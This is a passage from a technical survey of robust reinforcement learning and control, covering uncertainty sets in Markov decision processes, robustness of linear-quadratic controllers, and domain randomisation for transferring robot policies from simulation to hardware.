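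This robustness has a drawback. The learner needs less data because it has a different goal, which gives less weight to the distant future. A stock policy planned with d = 0.1 gives little weight to a shortage 50 days away, even if the nominal model predicts it well.

Chi-square sets have the opposite effect. The most recent bounds that Chen and colleagues report show a need for at least

SA · T³ · (1 + σT) / ε²

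samples, which for T = 100 and σ = 1 is about 100 times the ordinary requirement. Robust value iteration achieves this rate, up to logarithms, when σ is at least about 1 or at most about 1/T². In between, the known upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most √T.

Chi-square sets need more data because they can magnify small errors in the estimated probability of a rare event. If a disaster has nominal probability q, the adversary can raise it to q + √(σq(1 − q)), which is about 0.0101 when q = 0.0001 and σ = 1. A learner with 1,000 samples will usually have seen no disaster, so it will estimate both q and the worst-case probability as zero. Its error is then 0.0001 in the nominal model and 0.0101 in the worst case. A total variation set adds the same d to the true and estimated probabilities, so the error stays at 0.0001.

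Shi and colleagues extended their upper bounds to offline learning from data in which every state-action pair makes up at least a share μ of the records. In these bounds, 1/μ replaces SA, the number of state-action pairs, so if the rarest pair appears once in 10,000 records, the bound is the same as for a problem with 10,000 pairs. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the optimal rate for long-run average reward, instead of discounted reward, for total variation sets with a simulator. It leaves online learning and other divergences open.

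### States that training never reaches

Many learners cannot choose which states to sample. They have to act in the training environment and learn from the states they reach. Lu and colleagues used an example with two states and two actions to prove that robust learning can be impossible under this restriction.

The system starts in a good state, where the reward is 1 per step, and under the nominal model it stays there forever. In the bad state, the reward is zero, and one action returns the system to the good state with high probability while the other does so with low probability. The uncertainty set lets the adversary move the system from the good state to the bad one with probability d, so the choice of action in the bad state affects the worst-case value. The learner never visits the bad state in training, so it can only guess which action is better.

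With d = 0.1, return probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and episodes of three steps, the wrong action lowers the worst-case value by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. A guess is wrong half the time, so the average loss is 0.04 per episode, and more training does not reduce it. Similarly, a shop whose simulated supplier is never late cannot learn which emergency supplier is faster.

The problem remains if training reaches the bad state only very rarely. If the chance of reaching it in an episode is 2⁻ᵀ, where T is the horizon, a learner with a horizon of 30 would need about a billion episodes to see it once. A simulator that can start in the bad state avoids this problem.

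Lu and colleagues also found a condition under which online learning works. If the worst state has a robust value of zero, the learner can calculate, without visiting that state, how much the adversary can gain by sending the system there. One way to meet the condition is to have a fail state with zero reward and no exit. Under this condition, the worst case over the total variation set equals (1 − d) times the worst case over the distributions that raise no nominal probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − d). These distributions give no probability to states that the nominal model rules out.

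Their algorithm uses this in three steps, which it repeats in every episode.

1. It estimates the nominal transition probabilities from the counts so far.
2. It solves the robust Bellman equation with these estimates, adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried.
3. It follows the resulting policy for one episode and adds the new transitions to its counts.

The bonus makes the learner explore by raising the estimated value of rarely tried actions above what their past results suggest. The learner needs on the order of T² · SA · min(T, 1/d)/ε² episodes, which depends on the problem's size in the same way as the bound of Shi and colleagues for learning with a simulator.

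### A stock system with a fail state

Lu and colleagues applied their result to a larger stock problem in theory, but ran no experiment on it. The state is the number of units in stock, which can be negative if customers are waiting for goods. The shop pays a fixed cost for each order, plus costs for units in storage and for customers who wait. If the backlog exceeds a limit B, the system enters a fail state with the maximum cost and stays there. The learner trains on simulated or historical demand, and the uncertainty set covers shifts in the demand distribution of up to d in total variation.

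With room for I units and orders of up to Q, the number of episodes needed is on the order of

T² · (I + B) · Q · min(T, 1/d) / ε².

The bound does not depend on the largest possible demand, because all backlogs beyond the limit count as the same state. For 50 units of storage, a backlog limit of 10, orders of up to 20, 30-day episodes and d = 0.1, the bound gives about 120 million episodes to reach an error of 1% of the maximum reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. Running that many is feasible only in a fast simulator. The bound covers the hardest problem of this size, so a typical one may need far fewer episodes.

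The fail state makes learning possible but makes the model less realistic. Lu and colleagues define the adversary's options in terms of the next stock level, because every shift in demand of size d causes a shift in stock levels of at most d. However, some shifts in stock levels could not result from any change in demand. With 50 units on the shelf and a maximum demand of 20, no demand could push the backlog past its limit within a day, yet the adversary may still send the system straight to the fail state with probability 0.1, whatever the order. If it does so every day, the system has only about a 4% chance of avoiding the fail state for 30 days. The guarantee remains valid, but the policy is partly designed to guard against failures that no order could prevent.

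### Online learning without a fail state

*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) dropped the fail state by using chi-square and KL sets. For chi-square sets, its algorithm needs on the order of T⁵ · (1 + σ) · SA/ε² samples, and the paper proved that no online algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

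These sets remove the difficulty by definition, since they exclude any transition that the nominal model rules out. In the example with the good and bad states, the adversary could never reach the bad state. The guarantee is correct, but it offers no protection if deployment reaches a state that training could not. That may be enough if the designer wants robustness to a different mix of a shop's usual customers, but not if the concern is the shop's first supply failure.

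The result for KL sets is much weaker. The proven requirement includes a factor of exp(2T²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at a horizon of T = 5. The corresponding lower bound has no such factor, so the true requirement could be far smaller. Both bounds grow as the smallest relevant transition probability shrinks, for much the same reason that rare disasters are hard to handle with chi-square sets. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies the same problem.

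All these bounds grow with the number of states, which is a problem for a chain of warehouses with many products. One solution is to describe each state and action by d′ known features and to assume that every transition distribution is a weighted average of d′ unknown distributions, with the features as weights. The adversary then changes those shared distributions instead of each state's own. For this setting, Liu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, developed an online algorithm. Its average loss after K episodes is on the order of d′ · T · min(T, 1/d)/√K, which does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm also rarely changes its policy, which saves much of the computation.

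Li and colleagues went further and allowed continuous states, such as litres of fuel. Their uncertainty set consists of mixtures of a few complete models, called generating kernels. In their supply chain example, the state records the stock on hand and on order at each of several levels, and the models differ only in the average demand rate. A designer might include one model each for the low, normal and peak seasons. The learner needs only samples from each model, and the number required grows as 1/ε², the best possible rate. If the learner approximates values with a limited family of functions, the approximation error remains.

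A mixture of extremes does not always cover the cases between them. Suppose demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random arrivals, with an average of either 5 or 15 a day. An equal mixture of the two averages 10 but has a variance of 35, because it alternates between quiet and busy days. Poisson demand with a steady average of 10 has a variance of only 10. No mixture of the two models reproduces it, so the designer would have to add it as a third model.

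### Who chooses the radius

A robust guarantee holds only within the chosen uncertainty set, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge is often "hand-picked". In the one-day shop, the shopkeeper orders two units with a radius of 0.1 and one unit with a radius of 0.3. One could object that the shopkeeper has only replaced a guess about demand with a guess about the radius.

If the only problem is a short record, the radius can be set from the data. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With three demand levels, six events are neither certain nor impossible, such as "at least one customer". By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that a given event's recorded frequency exceeds its true probability by d or more after n independent days is at most exp(−2nd²). The chance that the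 true distribution lies outside a radius of d is therefore at most 6 · exp(−2nd²).

For d = 0.2 and 60 days, this is just under 5%. A shopkeeper with 60 days of records can therefore be 95% confident that a radius of 0.2 is large enough, and at that radius ordering two units is still as good as ordering one. With 60 or more days of records, sampling error alone does not justify the smaller order. After 250 days, the radius needed falls to about 0.1. Choosing the radius this way makes robust planning a form of the pessimism that protects offline learners from errors caused by limited data.

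A shopkeeper cannot learn how much demand will change next season just by collecting more records. Li and colleagues mention that researchers commonly build an uncertainty set from recorded trajectories or by varying the main parameters of a simulator. The shopkeeper could compare past seasons and use the largest shift between them as the set's radius. This is better than an arbitrary number, but it assumes that future changes will be no larger than past ones.

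Another approach replaces the fixed set with a penalty. The adversary may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty c for each unit of probability it moves. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, give online learning guarantees for both versions. In the shop example, if c is between 10 and 20, the adversary moves no probability against a one-unit order, because the penalty would exceed the 10 it could gain. Against a two-unit order, it turns every two-customer day into an empty one, and the worst case is 7 − 0.6 × (20 − c). One unit becomes the better order when c falls below about 16.7. The shop must still choose c, and the theory does not determine whether it should be 15 or 18.

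It is more useful to calculate the radius at which the decision changes and then ask whether a shift of that size is plausible. In the one-day shop, the shopkeeper only has to judge whether the share of empty days could rise from 10% to more than 30%, with the busiest days becoming rarer by the same amount. Someone who knows the neighbourhood may be able to judge that even if they could not have chosen a value for the radius d.

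This becomes harder as the problem grows, because each state and time step has its own switching point. In the two-day shop, one unit becomes the better order at d = 0.2 on the last day but only at about 0.42 on the first. A designer cannot inspect thousands of these points individually. They can, however, compute policies for several radii and test each one under demand patterns not used in planning.

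## Linear feedback controllers with a wrong model

In a feedback controller, a modelling error affects the state at every step and can turn a loop that damps disturbances into one that amplifies them. Linear-quadratic control is the standard setting for studying this because the best controller has an exact formula and one can calculate the point at which it fails.

### One wrong number

Let x be a deviation from a target, u the control and w random noise with mean zero, independent from step to step. The simplest linear system is

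xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

If a is above 1, deviations grow when left alone. The designer wants the lowest long-run average of q·x² + r·u², which penalises both deviations and control effort. The best achievable future cost from state x has the form P·x² plus a constant, so the controller should choose u to minimise r·u² + P·(ax + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −k·x, with k = aP/(r + P) and P = q + a²rP/(r + P).

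For a = 1.2, q = 3.8 and r = 1, the solution is P = 5 and k = 1. With this gain, each step multiplies the state by a − 1, which is 0.2 if the model is right. The table gives the average cost when the model is wrong, starting from noise with a variance of 1.

| True conditions | Factor per step | Cost with a gain of 1 | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, as designed | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
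| a = 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| a = 1.9 | 0.9 | 25.3 | 7.0 |
| a = 2.1 | 1.1 | unbounded | 7.7 |
| a = 1.2, noise twice as large | 0.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

At a = 1.5, the controller's cost is only 12% above the minimum for that system. At a = 1.9, the loop is still stable, but the cost is more than three times the minimum. At a = 2.1, the loop is unstable, and a deviation grows 117-fold in 50 steps. A controller designed for a = 2.1 would have stabilized that system at a cost of 7.7.

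Doubling the noise quadruples the cost but cannot destabilise the loop, because the factor per step does not depend on w. The gain of 1 also remains optimal. Larger noise is therefore only a covariate shift for the controller, whereas a change in a also changes the right action. This holds only if the controller observes the state exactly and the noise has no predictable part. If the noise included a steady wind, for example, the controller should add a constant push to counter it.

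### Acting on an estimated state

Controllers that observe the full state can tolerate large errors in the assumed strength of their actuator. In the example, the loop stays stable if the actuator is between 0.2 and 2.2 times as strong as assumed. In continuous time, every optimal linear-quadratic controller tolerates any strength above half the assumed one.

Most controllers have only noisy measurements of part of the state. The standard solution, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, adds a Kalman filter. The filter estimates the state by combining the model's prediction with each new measurement, and the controller treats this estimate as the true state. If the noise is Gaussian and the model is right, this combination of filter and controller is optimal.

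Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked how much model error such controllers are certain to tolerate. The abstract reads, in full, "There are none." The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. If the actuator is m times as strong as the filter assumes, stability requires

m < 1 + 1/(f · d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

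Here q is the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. With q = σ = 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger than assumed destabilises the loop. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Since f and d are always above 4, an excess of 6.25% destabilises the loop in this example whatever the values of q and σ. The filter predicts each movement from the assumed actuator strength, so an error in that strength corrupts the estimates the controller uses.

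Doyle's counterexample rules out a universal robustness guarantee for LQG controllers, but it does not show that they are fragile in general. He concluded that engineers have to test each design, and he suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. In his example, the disturbance acts on both state variables. If the designer instead assumes that it enters only through the actuator, with q = 1, the limit on m rises from 1.08 for σ = 1 to about 6 for σ = 1,000,000, because a larger σ makes the filter rely less on its model and more on the sensor.

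### Bounding the worst disturbance

H-infinity control, developed in the 1980s, drops the assumption of random noise. It chooses the controller that minimizes the worst-case ratio of total cost to disturbance energy (the sum of w² over time).

In the scalar example with a = 1.2, the worst disturbance for a gain of 1 is a long, steady push. A push of size 1 holds the state at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, for a cost of 4.8 × 1.25² = 7.5 per step. Independent noise with the same energy gives a cost of 5. A gain of 1.2 makes the factor multiplying the state at each step zero, so every disturbance disappears after one step and its timing no longer matters. Both costs become 5.24, the lowest worst case any controller can achieve. Compared with the gain of 1, this H-infinity controller has a 4.8% higher cost under ordinary noise and a 30% lower cost under the worst disturbance.

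A bound on the effect of disturbances also protects against model errors. If the true a exceeds the assumed one by e, the next state contains an extra e·x, which acts like a disturbance of that size. With a gain of 1, a disturbance produces deviations at most 1.25 times its size, where size is the square root of energy. If 1.25 × |e| is below 1, the effect shrinks with each trip around the loop, so the loop is stable. This guarantees stability up to a = 2.0. The H-infinity controller's gain of 1.2 extends the guarantee to a = 2.2, which covers the case a = 2.1 where the ordinary controller failed. The argument holds even if e changes from step to step.

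The extra caution reduces performance only slightly in this example, but it can reduce it more in others. Hajar, Kargin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* that H-infinity control can be overly conservative because it prepares for disturbances that random noise would almost never produce.

### An adversary that chooses the noise

Distributionally robust linear-quadratic control lies between these two designs. The designer starts from a nominal noise distribution, often built from recorded disturbances, and considers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square movement of probability mass that turns one distribution into the other. For two zero-mean Gaussian distributions of a single variable, it is the difference in their standard deviations. The designer then solves a minimax problem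 to find the controller with the lowest worst-case expected cost over these distributions.

With a radius of zero this is the ordinary regulator, and Hajar and colleagues show that it approaches H-infinity control as the radius grows.

The effect on the controller depends on what the adversary may do. If the adversary must fix the noise distribution in advance, with zero mean and no correlation over time, it can only make the noise larger. In the scalar example with a radius of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2 and the cost from 5 to 7.2, but the best gain is still 1. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* that the ordinary controller is already robust to this kind of change when it observes the full state.

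The result is different if the adversary sees the state before choosing the noise. *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (Kim and Yang, 2021) replaces the fixed ball with a penalty λ on the squared distance from the recorded noise. *Mean-Covariance Turnpikes in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Wu and Ji, 2026) gives formulas for the best responses in this game. The adversary shifts the noise by an amount proportional to the state. With λ = 10, the shift is about 0.11·x in the scalar example, so the controller in effect faces a = 1.31 instead of 1.2, and the best gain rises to 1.10.

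The gain returns to 1 as λ grows and approaches the H-infinity value of 1.2 as λ falls towards 5.24. Kim and Yang established this link to H-infinity control for the general case. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018), the gain does not depend on the variance of the recorded noise. This version of the problem therefore gives some protection against an error in a, unlike the version in which the adversary only enlarges the noise.

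Hajar and colleagues let the adversary correlate the noise over time without observing the state. The optimal controller then needs infinitely many internal variables. They compute it numerically and then find the closest controller with any chosen finite number of internal variables.

### Why linear policies remain optimal

Taşkesen and colleagues proved that an affine policy is optimal for a controller with noisy, partial measurements and an unknown noise distribution, even when nonlinear policies are allowed. An affine policy adds a constant to a weighted sum of the measurements. The result assumes that the nominal noise is Gaussian with zero mean and that the noise terms are uncorrelated. The proof bounds the value of the game from above and below.

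1. Under an affine policy, the expected cost depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise. Restricting the controller to affine policies, and allowing the adversary every distribution with permitted means and covariances, gives an upper bound on the value.
2. Against Gaussian noise, the controller's best response is affine. Restricting the adversary to Gaussian distributions therefore gives a lower bound.
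3. Both bounds come from the same finite-dimensional problem, except that one minimises first and the other maximises first. The problem is convex for the controller and linear for the adversary, so a classical minimax theorem makes the two bounds equal.

The controller can cancel a predictable bias in the noise with a constant term, so the adversary gains nothing by adding one. The worst-case noise therefore has mean zero, and the best policy is purely linear. The worst-case noise is also Gaussian, with a covariance at least as large as the nominal one in every direction.

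With partial measurements, larger noise does change the controller, because the filter combines its prediction with the sensor reading according to their error variances. If both variances are 1, each gets half the weight. If the designer allows for a sensor variance of 4, the sensor's weight falls to 0.2. Taşkesen and colleagues recommend that designers who doubt their noise model enlarge the noise covariance and solve the ordinary problem. In their experiments, the exact robust policy greatly reduced worst-case costs and performed almost as well as the nominal policy when the nominal distribution was right.

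That rule assumes a correct model of the system itself. In Doyle's example with q = 1, raising the assumed disturbance from σ = 1 to σ = 100 cuts the excess actuator strength that the controller tolerates from 5.6% to 1.9%. Doyle noted that engineers often assumed larger noise as an informal way to make controllers less sensitive, but in his example this made the controller more sensitive. A designer who follows the rule should still check how much actuator error the new controller tolerates.

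### The price of a larger radius

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, calculated how much a robust controller can lose compared with one designed for the true noise distribution. They place the ball around recorded noise samples and consider only linear policies and zero-mean noise. If the ball contains the true distribution, the relative extra cost is at most

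2ρ · (2s + ρ) / v,

where s is the largest standard deviation of the recorded noise in any direction and v is the smallest variance of the true noise. With s = v = 1, the bound is 4% for a radius of 0.01, 42% for 0.1 and 600% for 1. It grows almost linearly while the radius is small and quadratically once ρ is large compared with s.

A small radius sacrifices little performance but requires more data, since the ball must still contain the true distribution. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is the radius and d is the number of noise terms over the whole control period. A two-state system has more than a dozen noise terms over just five steps, so halving the radius multiplies the number of samples needed by more than 8,000.

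Martin and Belgioioso tested the bound on such a system with 50 to 50,000 samples. The theory requires far more samples and assumes noise with lighter tails, but the bound still captured how the extra cost grew with the radius. With 50 or 100 samples, a somewhat larger radius initially reduced the true cost, because the controller relied less on chance features of the sample. With more data, any increase in the radius made performance worse. Robustness to the noise distribution was therefore most useful when the designer had few records, as with the shopkeeper's 60 days of sales. The analysis assumes the system matrices are known, so the bound accounts for a wrong noise distribution but not a wrong a.

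### Trusting, guarding or averaging

When the system is uncertain, the designer can treat the estimated model as correct (certainty equivalence), design for the worst model in a set around it (robust control), or optimise average performance over models drawn from that set (domain randomisation).

In the scalar example, suppose the estimate of a is 1.2 and the true a is uniformly distributed between 0.7 and 1.7. The three approaches give the following results.

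| Approach | Gain | Cost at a = 1.2 | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 1.00 | **5.00** | 5.65 | 9.4 |
| Average over the range | 1.07 | 5.03 | **5.59** | 8.2 |
| Guard against the worst case | 1.20 | 5.24 | 5.76 | **7.0** |

The differences in average cost are small here because all three gains stabilise every system in the range. If a ranges from 0.3 to 2.1, a gain of 1 fails to stabilise systems with a above 2, so its average cost is infinite. The gain with the lowest average cost is then 1.19, almost the same as the worst-case gain of 1.20. Minimising the average cost therefore requires a gain that stabilises practically the whole range, and the trade-off between costs within the range only affects the choice among such gains.

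Fujinami and colleagues analysed how quickly each approach improves with data. The learner runs N experiments with random control inputs, estimates every entry of the system matrices by least squares, and computes a region that probably contains the true matrices. Domain randomisation draws its models uniformly from this region. The table shows how fast the extra cost over the ideal controller shrinks as N grows, and how much data the proof requires before that rate applies. It omits constants and terms common to all three approaches.

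| Approach | Extra cost after N experiments | Data needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | trace(H·F⁻¹) / N | P¹⁰ |
| Guard against the worst case | n · ‖H·F⁻¹‖ / N | the larger of P⁴ and 1/h² |
| Average over the region | trace(H·F⁻¹) / N | P¹¹ · B¹⁶ |

H measures how much an error in each of the n unknown parameters raises the cost, and F measures how much information an experiment gives about each parameter. P is the size of the ideal controller's cost matrix, and B is the larger of 1 and the size of the matrix that describes the effect of the control. h is how far the parameters can move while a controller designed for one system in the region still stabilises all the others.

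All three extra costs fall in proportion to 1/N. For robust control, earlier proofs had shown only 1/√N. At that rate, a hundred times as much data reduces the bound tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The bounds still differ in how they combine errors. If three parameters contribute 10, 1 and 1, the trace is their sum, 12, while the robust bound is three times the largest, 30. No method can improve on the trace by more than a constant factor. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is slower, but have not proved it.

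Robust control can make up for a wrong model when data are scarce. In one example, the true a is 1.05 and the penalty on control is 1,000 times the penalty on deviations, so the best controller makes only small corrections. If a is estimated as 1.01, the controller designed for that estimate has a gain of 0.0424. Deviations are then multiplied by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076 at each step, so they slowly grow without limit. A controller designed for the largest plausible a stabilises the system for every plausible a, as long as the plausible values all lie between 0.3 and 1.8.

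In this example, h is 0.75, so 1/h² is less than 2. A general formula that works for any system would give h = 2 × 10⁻¹³. The data requirements are loose. P is about 112, so P⁴ is about 160 million and P¹⁰ is about 3 × 10²⁰. These amounts of data are sufficient for the proofs but not necessary in practice, so they are weak evidence about which method works first.

The evidence for using domain randomisation when data is scarce comes from simulations. The proofs require even more data for domain randomisation than for certainty equivalence. But in 500 simulated runs on an unstable system with three state variables, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence.

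The sampling region must shrink as data accumulate, because the bound for domain randomisation includes a term proportional to the variance of the sampled models. If the designer keeps the region fixed, that term never disappears.

### Finding a controller for many systems

A formula gives the best controller for one linear system, but no such formula is known for minimizing the average cost over several systems. Practitioners therefore use policy gradient, which gradually adjusts the controller's gains to reduce that average. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that policy gradient finds the best controller for a sample of systems if the systems are similar enough.

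In the scalar example, the proof requires the values of a to differ by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, although a single gain can stabilise any range narrower than 2. To get a stable starting point, the method first discounts future costs so heavily that even a gain of zero has a finite cost, then gradually removes the discount. For a = 1.2, this requires a discount factor below 1/1.2², or about 0.69.

Later work improved the search. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) showed in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that drawing new systems at every step also reaches the best controller under suitable settings, and that it gives better and more consistent results than reusing a fixed sample. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) lowers the average cost at every step while keeping the loop stable, but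 needs an extra condition to guarantee the global optimum.

Sometimes no single gain stabilises every possible system. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a system in which a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Stability requires a gain within 1 of the true a, and no gain is within 1 of both values. A controller that uses the previous state can stabilise both systems with the rule uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁. Without control, two steps multiply the state by a² = 1.21 whatever the sign of a, so the controller can choose the sign of its correction from the previous state without knowing the sign of a.

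For three or more systems, no general procedure can determine how much memory is enough, so Fujinami and colleagues lengthen the memory until training succeeds. On ten versions of an inverted pendulum, with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, the cost began to fall substantially only when the controller used the last five states.

Memory does not always help a linear controller. Suppose a control input u changes the state by b·u, where b is either 1.1 or −1.1. The direction in which the actuator pushes is then unknown, and no linear controller stabilises both systems. A nonlinear controller could apply a small push, measure which way the state moves, and set the direction of its later pushes accordingly.

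### Beyond linear systems

The effects of noise and model error are no longer clearly separate once the system is nonlinear. If the control in the scalar example cannot exceed 2 in size, the maximum control only keeps a deviation of 10 from growing, since 1.2 × 10 − 2 = 10. Any larger deviation grows without limit unless the noise happens to push it back, and more noise makes such deviations more likely. An increase in noise that only raised the cost of the linear loop can therefore make the loop with limited control fail, even though the model of a is exactly right.

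The worst case also becomes harder to compute. In linear-quadratic problems it often has a formula, and for a small robust MDP like the stock-control example one can solve each state separately. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* that in general problems the worst transition probabilities usually have no explicit formula and change whenever the policy does. They derived exact rates of change for problems with finitely many states and actions, but their formulas need further conditions when the states are continuous.

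Averaging is easier to extend to nonlinear systems, because it only requires simulating many systems and adjusting the policy. In a test by Fujinami and colleagues on a nonlinear pendulum, it again did better than treating the estimate as exact when data were scarce, and it improved at the same rate with more data. They did not prove this for nonlinear systems, and their theory for linear systems assumes that the sampled family contains the true system. A robot's simulator may violate that assumption by leaving out friction or flexing parts, so that no choice of its parameters reproduces the hardware.

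## Robots trained in simulation and run on hardware

Learning to walk or handle objects by trial and error can take years of practice, and a robot would break before it finished. Researchers therefore often train the policy in a physics simulator and then run it on the real machine. This causes a dynamics shift, because real motors, contacts and delays differ from simulated ones. If the policy relies on cameras, there is also an observation shift. Roboticists call the combined mismatch the reality gap.

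### Training on many simulators

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used domain randomisation to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table.

1. The program drew a set of physical parameters μ from fixed ranges and loaded them into the simulator.
2. The current policy controlled the simulated arm for about four seconds, without access to μ.
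3. The learning algorithm adjusted the policy to increase its expected return.
4. The next episode began with a new draw of μ.

The objective is the widened average, here the mean of J(π, M_μ) over all draws of μ, where M_μ is the simulator with parameters μ. A policy can score well on this average and still fail on a few draws. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) describe EPOpt, a variant that optimises the average over only the worst-scoring draws.

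The ranges differed considerably between two other early projects. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop.

| Parameter | Arm | Hand | Minitaur |
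|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 0.25 to 4 times the default | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Contact friction | coefficient of 0.1 to 5 | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default | coefficient of 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Motor or controller strength | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1.5 times | 0.8 to 1.2 times |
| Delay | 1 to 8 ms on average, added to each 40 ms step | 80 ms for each motor, with probability one half | 0 to 40 ms |

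The Minitaur team took the robot apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and randomized the simulation parameters within small margins around the measured values. Peng and colleagues did little calibration and randomized over wide ranges instead.

Visual randomisation works the same way. In some tests, the block in the robot hand had no sensors, so a neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. In the training images, the cameras shifted by up to 1.5 mm and turned by up to 3°, four to six lights shone from random positions, the robot's colour varied, and the contrast ranged from 50% to 150%.

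Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, measured the effect of visual randomisation. A network trained without it estimated the cube's orientation with an error of 4° on rendered images and 129° on real ones, about as bad as random guessing, which would average about 127°. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° on rendered images and 7.8° on real ones.

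Physical randomisation had similarly large effects on hardware. On the real arm, a policy trained with it succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, while the same kind of policy trained without it failed in all 10. The hand achieved a median of 13 consecutive rotations with all randomisations and 0 without them. Leaving out only the randomisation of physical parameters reduced the median to 2, as did leaving out only the added effects that the simulator did not otherwise model, such as delays and slack in the tendons. With randomisation, the hand needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years in a single fixed simulator.

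### Why memory helps

Suppose each unit of push moves a puck 1 cm on a rough table and 2 cm on a smooth one, and both tables are equally common in training. A policy without memory takes only the remaining distance x as input, so it applies the same rule on both tables. If it pushes with strength k·x, the remaining distance is (1 − k)·x on the rough table and (1 − 2k)·x on the smooth one. The average squared miss is smallest at k = 0.6. From 10 cm away, the puck then stops 4 cm short on the rough table and 2 cm past the target on the smooth one. A second push by the same rule leaves misses of 1.6 cm and 0.4 cm.

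A policy with memory can compare its first push with how far the puck moved, infer which table it is on, and hit the target exactly with the second push. The memory is usually a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step. The network learns to estimate friction without a separate objective for it, because doing so raises the average return.

On the real arm, a recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, compared with 67% of 12 trials for a memoryless one. With so few trials, the gap could be due to chance. The hand's median was 13 rotations with memory and 3 to 3.5 without, but Andrychowicz and colleagues collected those results at different times, and repairs to the robot in between could account for some of the difference.

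### A hand that turns a Rubik's Cube

Choosing the ranges for the hand had taken months of manual tuning. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a method they call automatic domain randomisation.

1. Each range starts as a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its range, draws the others as usual, and counts how many goals the policy reaches.
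3. Once it has enough such episodes, it moves the edge outwards if the average count is above an upper threshold and inwards if it is below a lower one.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Real gravity does not vary this much, but the researchers hoped that with enough variety, the network would have to learn to adapt because it could not memorise a solution for each case.

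They first tested the method on the block task, with ten trials per policy on the real hand. Each trial ended after 50 successful rotations, a drop or a timeout.

| Policy | Mean rotations in simulation | Mean rotations on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, fixed ranges from 2018 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
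| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | **32.0** |

The third and fourth policies performed almost equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did about five times as well on the robot. Testing only in simulation would not have shown which to use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed ranges because the researchers had not retuned them after changing the hardware, although the new method was meant to avoid that work.

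For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software computed the solution and the policy had to carry out the moves. Solving a full scramble required 43 goals in a row: 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. With sensors inside the cube measuring the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half of this sequence in 6 of 10 trials and all of it in 2. With cameras alone, the hand completed half in 2 trials and all of it in none.

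With equal training, automatic ranges raised the mean number of goals only from 1.8 to 3.8. The best policy averaged 26.8 goals after months of training on a larger scale, so wider ranges alone cannot explain the improvement. The researchers had also improved the simulator by adding tendons and pulleys to the fingers and matching the simulated fingers' movements to recordings of the real hand.

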